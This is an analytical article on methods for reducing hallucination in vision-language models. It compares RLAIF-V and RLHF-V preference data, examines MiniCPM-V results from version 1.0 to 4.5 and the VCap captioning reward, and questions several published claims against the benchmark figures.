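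Training LLaVA 1.5 on RLAIF-V's data, labeled by open models, also reduced hallucination more than training it on the same amount of data from VLFeedback, which GPT-4V labeled. The share of descriptions with an invented object was 20.6% with RLAIF-V's data and 37.9% with VLFeedback. Better labels are unlikely to be the main reason, because people agreed with nearly as many of the VLFeedback pairs (92.3%) as the RLAIF-V pairs (96.7%).

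The two data sets differ in other ways that matter more. VLFeedback's answers come from 12 models, so the two answers in a pair often differ in style, and few of the answers are from LLaVA 1.5 itself. GPT-4V rates each answer on helpfulness and ethics as well as faithfulness to the image, and the answer with the higher average is preferred. Li and colleagues found that helpfulness and faithfulness scores had similar distributions, and suspect that an answer that seems helpful also gets credit for being accurate. They wanted broader improvements than a reduction in hallucinations, and their model Silkie, a version of Qwen-VL-Chat trained on this data, also improved at mathematics with images.

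Other studies found lower agreement between GPT-4V's ratings and people's. *Silkie* (2023), an earlier paper on the same data, reports 83.1% agreement on 100 comparisons. Li and colleagues later found 76% on 200, the same rate at which people agreed with each other.

The comparison with human corrections is more surprising. Trained on RLHF-V's data, LLaVA 1.5 still invented objects in 28.5% of its descriptions. When RLAIF-V generated and labelled new pairs for the same prompts, the rate fell to 10.1%. (The ablations are separate runs on different data, which is why the full method scores 10.1% here and 20.6% above.)

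Yu and colleagues attribute this to RLHF-V's released data, which contains no answers from LLaVA 1.5. Muffin wrote 38.7% of the answers and the original LLaVA 28.8%, with Zephyr_MM, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat supplying the rest. To show that these models fail on different kinds of questions from LLaVA 1.5, they compared scores across MMHal-Bench's eight question categories. The correlation with LLaVA 1.5 was −0.09 for Muffin and −0.08 for the original LLaVA, compared with 0.81 for OmniLMM. But each correlation uses only eight category scores per model, each based on 12 questions. With so few points, a measured −0.09 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.75 and 0.66.

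In a more informative experiment, they kept LLaVA 1.5's own rejected answers but replaced the preferred ones with the human-corrected texts. The rate was 25.7%, hardly better than with the human data alone. This change should have fixed most of the problem if the only trouble with RLHF-V's data were that training on it penalizes other models' mistakes. Apparently the preferred answers also have to resemble the model's own writing. That fits Yang and colleagues' argument about unfamiliar text and Yu and colleagues' own suggestion that the human texts introduced superficial patterns.

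Data from another model can still help. RLHF-V's corrections roughly halved LLaVA 1.5's hallucination rate, and adding them to RLAIF-V's data brought a further improvement. Pairs from OmniLMM's first round also reduced hallucination in four other models, including LLaVA 1.5 and two versions of MiniCPM-V, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself.

### "Super GPT-4V trustworthiness"

The final paper's title claims "super GPT-4V trustworthiness", and OpenBMB's *Model Card for RLAIF-V* says the 12B model achieves it in both written answers (generative tasks) and yes/no questions (discriminative tasks). The 12B model does beat GPT-4V on AMBER's yes/no questions, but its base model, OmniLMM, was already ahead of GPT-4V.

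On written answers, the 12B model beats GPT-4V by a wide margin on Object HalBench and by a good one on MHumanEval, where it made errors in 52 of 146 answers and GPT-4V in 67. On MMHal-Bench it trails by about four answers out of 96. With best-of-16 it leads by two, but GPT-4V had only one attempt at each question. Without best-of-N, the 7B model leads clearly only on Object HalBench, and its lead on MHumanEval is about two answers.

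Yu and colleagues also built a test, RefoMB, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4V's. It has 120 images and 360 prompts, with tasks that include describing people, reading text, writing stories and solving problems. GPT-4 judges which answer contains fewer hallucinations and which is better overall. It doesn't see the image, so it relies on a written description, averaging 706 words, that GPT-4V drafted and people corrected and extended. People checked 100 of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with 96.

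On the 99 prompts used for the main results, the 12B model won 58.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4V on trustworthiness but only 28.3% overall. On the other 261 prompts, the figures were 54.8% and 25.9%. GPT-4 thus rated the 12B model's answers as somewhat more accurate than GPT-4V's but usually less useful. The advantage in accuracy depended on the task. On the larger set, the 12B model won 65.6% of the trustworthiness comparisons for fine details but only 32.1% for reading text. The 7B model won less than half of the comparisons even on trustworthiness, with 47.2% on the first set and 44.4% on the second.

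One of the paper's examples shows how an answer can win on accuracy because it makes fewer claims. The question was where the people in a picture were positioned. GPT-4V described one person at a desk, facing the viewer, with hands over a calculator, an open book in front and binders to the right. The 12B model wrote that a woman was at a desk, using a calculator and a book. The woman was looking down at the book, so GPT-4 marked "facing forward" as a hallucination and preferred the 12B model's answer.

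## Use in MiniCPM-V and tests by other researchers

OpenBMB began using the two methods in its own models in early 2024 with OmniLMM-12B, which joins the image encoder EVA02-5B to the language model Zephyr-7B-β. OpenBMB's *OmniLMM-12B* page lists the RLHF-V corrections among the model's training data. PromptLayer's *OmniLMM-12B*, a third-party description, gives the model's Object HalBench results as 90.3% and 95.5%. These figures only make sense as the shares of answers and object mentions without a hallucination, which would put the hallucination rates at 9.7% and 4.5%.

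That is half the 19.4% that the final RLAIF-V paper reports for OmniLMM before training. RLAIF-V may have started from a version without the human corrections, or the testing may have differed. If it started from the released model, the 12B results reflect both methods.

### From MiniCPM-V 1.0 to 2.5

MiniCPM-V is a series of smaller models meant to run on phones and personal computers. *MiniCPM-V* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first three, which came out between February and May 2024. The table adds version 4.5 from August 2025. The last two columns give response-level and mention-level hallucination rates on Object HalBench.

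| Model | Parameters | Preference training | Answers | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 1.0 | 2.8 billion | None | 21.6% | 11.5% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.0 | 2.8 billion | RLAIF-V, labels from OmniLMM 12B | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | 8.5 billion | RLAIF-V, labels from LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 8.7 billion | RLAIF-V, extended to video | 9.3% | 5.2% |

Yao and colleagues credit both RLHF-V and RLAIF-V for version 2.5's low hallucination rates, but the training they describe is RLAIF-V. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and built 6,000 preference pairs from 3,000 images. For both 2.0 and 2.5, the labels came from a model with about four times as many parameters, so neither version learned from its own labels.

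The falling rates don't show how much preference training helped, because much else changed between versions. Version 2.0 kept the same language model as 1.0 but accepted images of up to 1.8 million pixels instead of 0.2 million and had an extra stage of pretraining that included text recognition. Version 2.5 switched to a much larger language model, Llama 3 8B, and added about two million instruction examples.

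Yao and colleagues tested version 2.5 with and without RLAIF-V. They report the shares of output free of hallucination, and the table shows the corresponding hallucination rates. OpenCompass is an average over 11 general tests, and MMMU is a test of college-level questions.

| Version 2.5 | Answers | Mentions | OpenCompass | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without RLAIF-V | 13.1% | 6.4% | 64.5 | 46.2 |
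| With RLAIF-V | 10.3% | 5.0% | 65.1 | 45.8 |

RLAIF-V reduced both hallucination rates by a little over a fifth, with no clear loss of general ability. But Object HalBench has only 300 images, so with one description per image, the improvement amounts to about eight fewer descriptions with hallucinations, which could be due to chance.

Most of the progress since version 1.0 was also there before the preference training. Version 1.0's rate was 21.6%, while version 2.5's was 13.1% without RLAIF-V and 10.3% with it. Even without RLAIF-V, version 2.5 was slightly ahead of GPT-4V, whose rates were 13.6% and 7.3%, although Yao and colleagues present that lead as a result of the two methods.

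The effect is much smaller than in the RLAIF-V paper, where the rate fell by 81% for LLaVA 1.5 and 77% for OmniLMM. Version 2.5 had less room to improve, but that probably isn't the whole reason, since OmniLMM's rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. The amount of training may also have mattered. The RLAIF-V paper used 16,000 prompts over four rounds, while Yao and colleagues describe a single, smaller set of pairs.

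A later version of the report, *Efficient GPT-4V level multimodal large language model for deployment on edge devices* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Communications*. Its main text replaces the RLAIF-V comparison with tests of high resolution and multi-stage training. In runs on a tenth of the data, removing high resolution lowered the general average from 54.1 to 48.5. The paper reports no hallucination scores for these runs, but they show that at least one of the other changes between versions had a large effect on what the model could read and recognise.

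### RLAIF-V beside reinforcement learning in version 4.5

By 2025, researchers were also using reinforcement learning to train vision-language models to reason step by step. In *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined this training with RLAIF-V, which uses a different kind of feedback.

In the reinforcement learning part, the model answers problems in mathematics, documents, charts and general reasoning, sometimes briefly and sometimes with long reasoning. An algorithm called GRPO then favours the answers that earn more reward than others to the same prompt. The reward is

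$$R=R_{\mathrm{acc}}+R_{\mathrm{format}}+R_{\mathrm{rep}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\tilde R_{\mathrm{rm}}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is for accuracy, $R_{\mathrm{format}}$ for following the required format, and $R_{\mathrm{rep}}$ penalises repetition. The last term, $\tilde R_{\mathrm{rm}}$, comes from a separate reward model trained on human preferences, with its scores standardised across the answers to each prompt. The reward model sees only the final answer, because such models judge long chains of reasoning poorly.

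The accuracy reward has two forms. If the correct answer is a few tokens long, fixed rules compare it with the model's answer, and Yu and colleagues report that these rules are right 98% of the time. Rules often fail on longer answers, which can be correctly worded in many ways. For those, the team uses RLPR, which derives the reward from the probability the model gives to the reference answer.

Both forms need a known answer. A request to describe a photograph has no single correct answer, but RLAIF-V can still be used because its labeller needs only the image and the claims. MiniCPM-V 4.5 therefore has a separate RLAIF-V stage, which uses DPO on preference pairs from images and videos. Yu and colleagues consider hallucination especially pronounced in video, but they don't report a hallucination score for videos alone.

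The team also used RLAIF-V's claim-level checks to help filter the examples of long reasoning that the model imitates before reinforcement learning. This addresses false statements in the text a model learns to imitate, which the RLHF-V paper identified as one cause of hallucination.

MiniCPM-V 4.5 did better than similar open models on two of three hallucination tests. The third, HallusionBench, consists of yes/no questions, many of them about illusions or edited images. Higher scores are better.

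| Model | Object HalBench, answers | MMHal-Bench, answers | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 9.3% | 19.4% | 61.2 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 12.3% | 22.9% | 63.2 |
| InternVL3 8B | 11.3% | 24.3% | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 13.7% | 31.6% | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 17.0% | 38.2% | 54.6 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the lead on the first two tests to RLAIF-V, but their ablations cover four other parts of the model and not RLAIF-V. Reasoning could also explain some of the lead. MiniCPM-V 4.5 ran in reasoning mode on these tests, while the InternVL3 and Qwen models ran without it. GLM-4.1V, the only other reasoning model in the table, trails MiniCPM-V 4.5 by about three answers out of 96 on MMHal-Bench and leads on HallusionBench.

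The model card, OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V-4_5*, also attributes the model's "trustworthy behaviors" to RLAIF-V and the multilingual method VisCPM, and claims that the model outperforms GPT-4o on MMHal-Bench. The technical report's results table has no MMHal-Bench figure for GPT-4o.

The newer model's Object HalBench rates are almost the same as those of version 2.5 from 15 months earlier, although it is far more capable. The test may be unable to show much more improvement at this level, or the newer model may name more objects and so have more chances to be wrong. Neither report gives object counts, which would help to decide between these explanations.

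Less information is available about the two 2026 releases. The card for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V-4.6*, from May, lists RLHF-V and RLAIF-V among the team's other projects but does not state whether either was used in training. It names HallusionBench among several tests on which the model, built on a 0.8-billion-parameter language model, reaches the level of the larger Qwen3.5 2B. Version 4.7 followed in October. A report by the Chinese technology news site IT Home (IT之家), *面壁智能发布端侧多模态大模型MiniCPM-V 4.7，3GB内存实现13+token/s解码* (2026), covers its size, speed and general ability but does not mention RLAIF-V or hallucination.

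### What others can use

OpenBMB has published RLAIF-V's code, data and trained models. Its project notes, in a copy on Trendshift, describe RLAIF-V as the alignment technique of MiniCPM-o, a sister series that also handles speech. The weights of RLAIF-V 12B, MiniCPM-V 4.5 and MiniCPM-V 4.6 carry the Apache 2.0 licence, so companies can use and modify them, unlike the RLHF-V corrections.

Other researchers have used parts of both projects. For example, Lee used the RLAIF-V 7B model, and Yang and colleagues used RLHF-V's weighting. Users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, have also uploaded copies of the RLAIF-V pairs. The copies make the data easy to find, but they are only weak evidence that anyone trained on it.

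Each pair in these copies comes with the names of the model that wrote the answers and the model that labelled them. Developers can therefore select pairs whose answers resemble their own model's writing, or use the code to generate new pairs from that model.

One of the pairs, which OmniLMM wrote and labelled, also illustrates the pressure to say less. The question is which of two teddy bears is for girls, and both answers choose the one on the left. The preferred answer mentions its pink colour scheme, while the rejected one describes a pink outfit and adds that the other bear is wearing no clothes. The rejected answer makes more claims about the picture, so the labeller has more to reject.

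### Rewarding coverage as well as accuracy

RLAIF-V's score counts wrong claims but not omissions, which fits the loss of coverage that Lee measured.

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward that covers both. A judge model receives the image, a reference caption and the caption to be scored. It looks for facts that only the reference includes and points on which the two captions disagree, then checks each against the image. It counts an omission only if the image supports the missing fact, and if the reference contradicts the image, it follows the image. The judge then gives separate scores for correctness, completeness and writing quality.

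Lu and colleagues analyse the reward with a simplified model. Suppose an image contains $N$ facts, of which the reference mentions $m$ at random, and the new caption has $c$ correct facts and $e$ errors. The chances that the caption includes everything in the reference, and that none of its errors conflicts with the reference, are

$$P_{\mathrm{comp}}=\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{c-i}{N-i},\qquad P_{\mathrm{corr}}=\prod_{j=0}^{e-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

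If an image contains 20 facts and the reference lists 5 of them, a caption with 15 correct facts passes the completeness check 19% of the time, and one with 18 passes 55% of the time. The reward therefore favours fuller captions even when the reference is short.

The judge is weaker at catching errors. In this model, it detects an error only if the reference covers the same point, so with these numbers it would miss a single error 75% of the time. RLAIF-V's labeller, by contrast, checks every claim.

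Training Qwen3-VL-8B with this reward made its captions more accurate without reducing their coverage. The table shows results on two captioning tests, CapMAS and DecapBench. Factuality and precision measure how much of a caption is correct, while coverage and recall measure how much of the image it conveys. Higher scores are better.

| Model | CapMAS factuality | CapMAS coverage | DecapBench precision | DecapBench recall |
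|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.3 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with VCap | 86.4 | 74.2 | 86.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.1 | 71.2 | 79.8 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.0 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4 | 72.0 | 83.8 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0 | 73.9 | 86.3 | 60.1 |

RLAIF-V is not in this comparison, so the results don't show which method is better, but they suggest that the loss of coverage Lee measured is avoidable. Lu and colleagues are testing their own method, and AI judges also produce the benchmark scores, so the results call for some caution. In a separate check, the VCap reward agreed with people's preferences between captions in 61.1% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

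The untrained models in the table give some idea of how much models hallucinated in 2026. Size alone made little difference. Qwen3-VL-235B has about 30 times as many parameters as the 8B version, but it scored about one point higher on factuality and three points lower on precision. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of the general-purpose models, but the CapMAS judge rejected about 18% of its statements.
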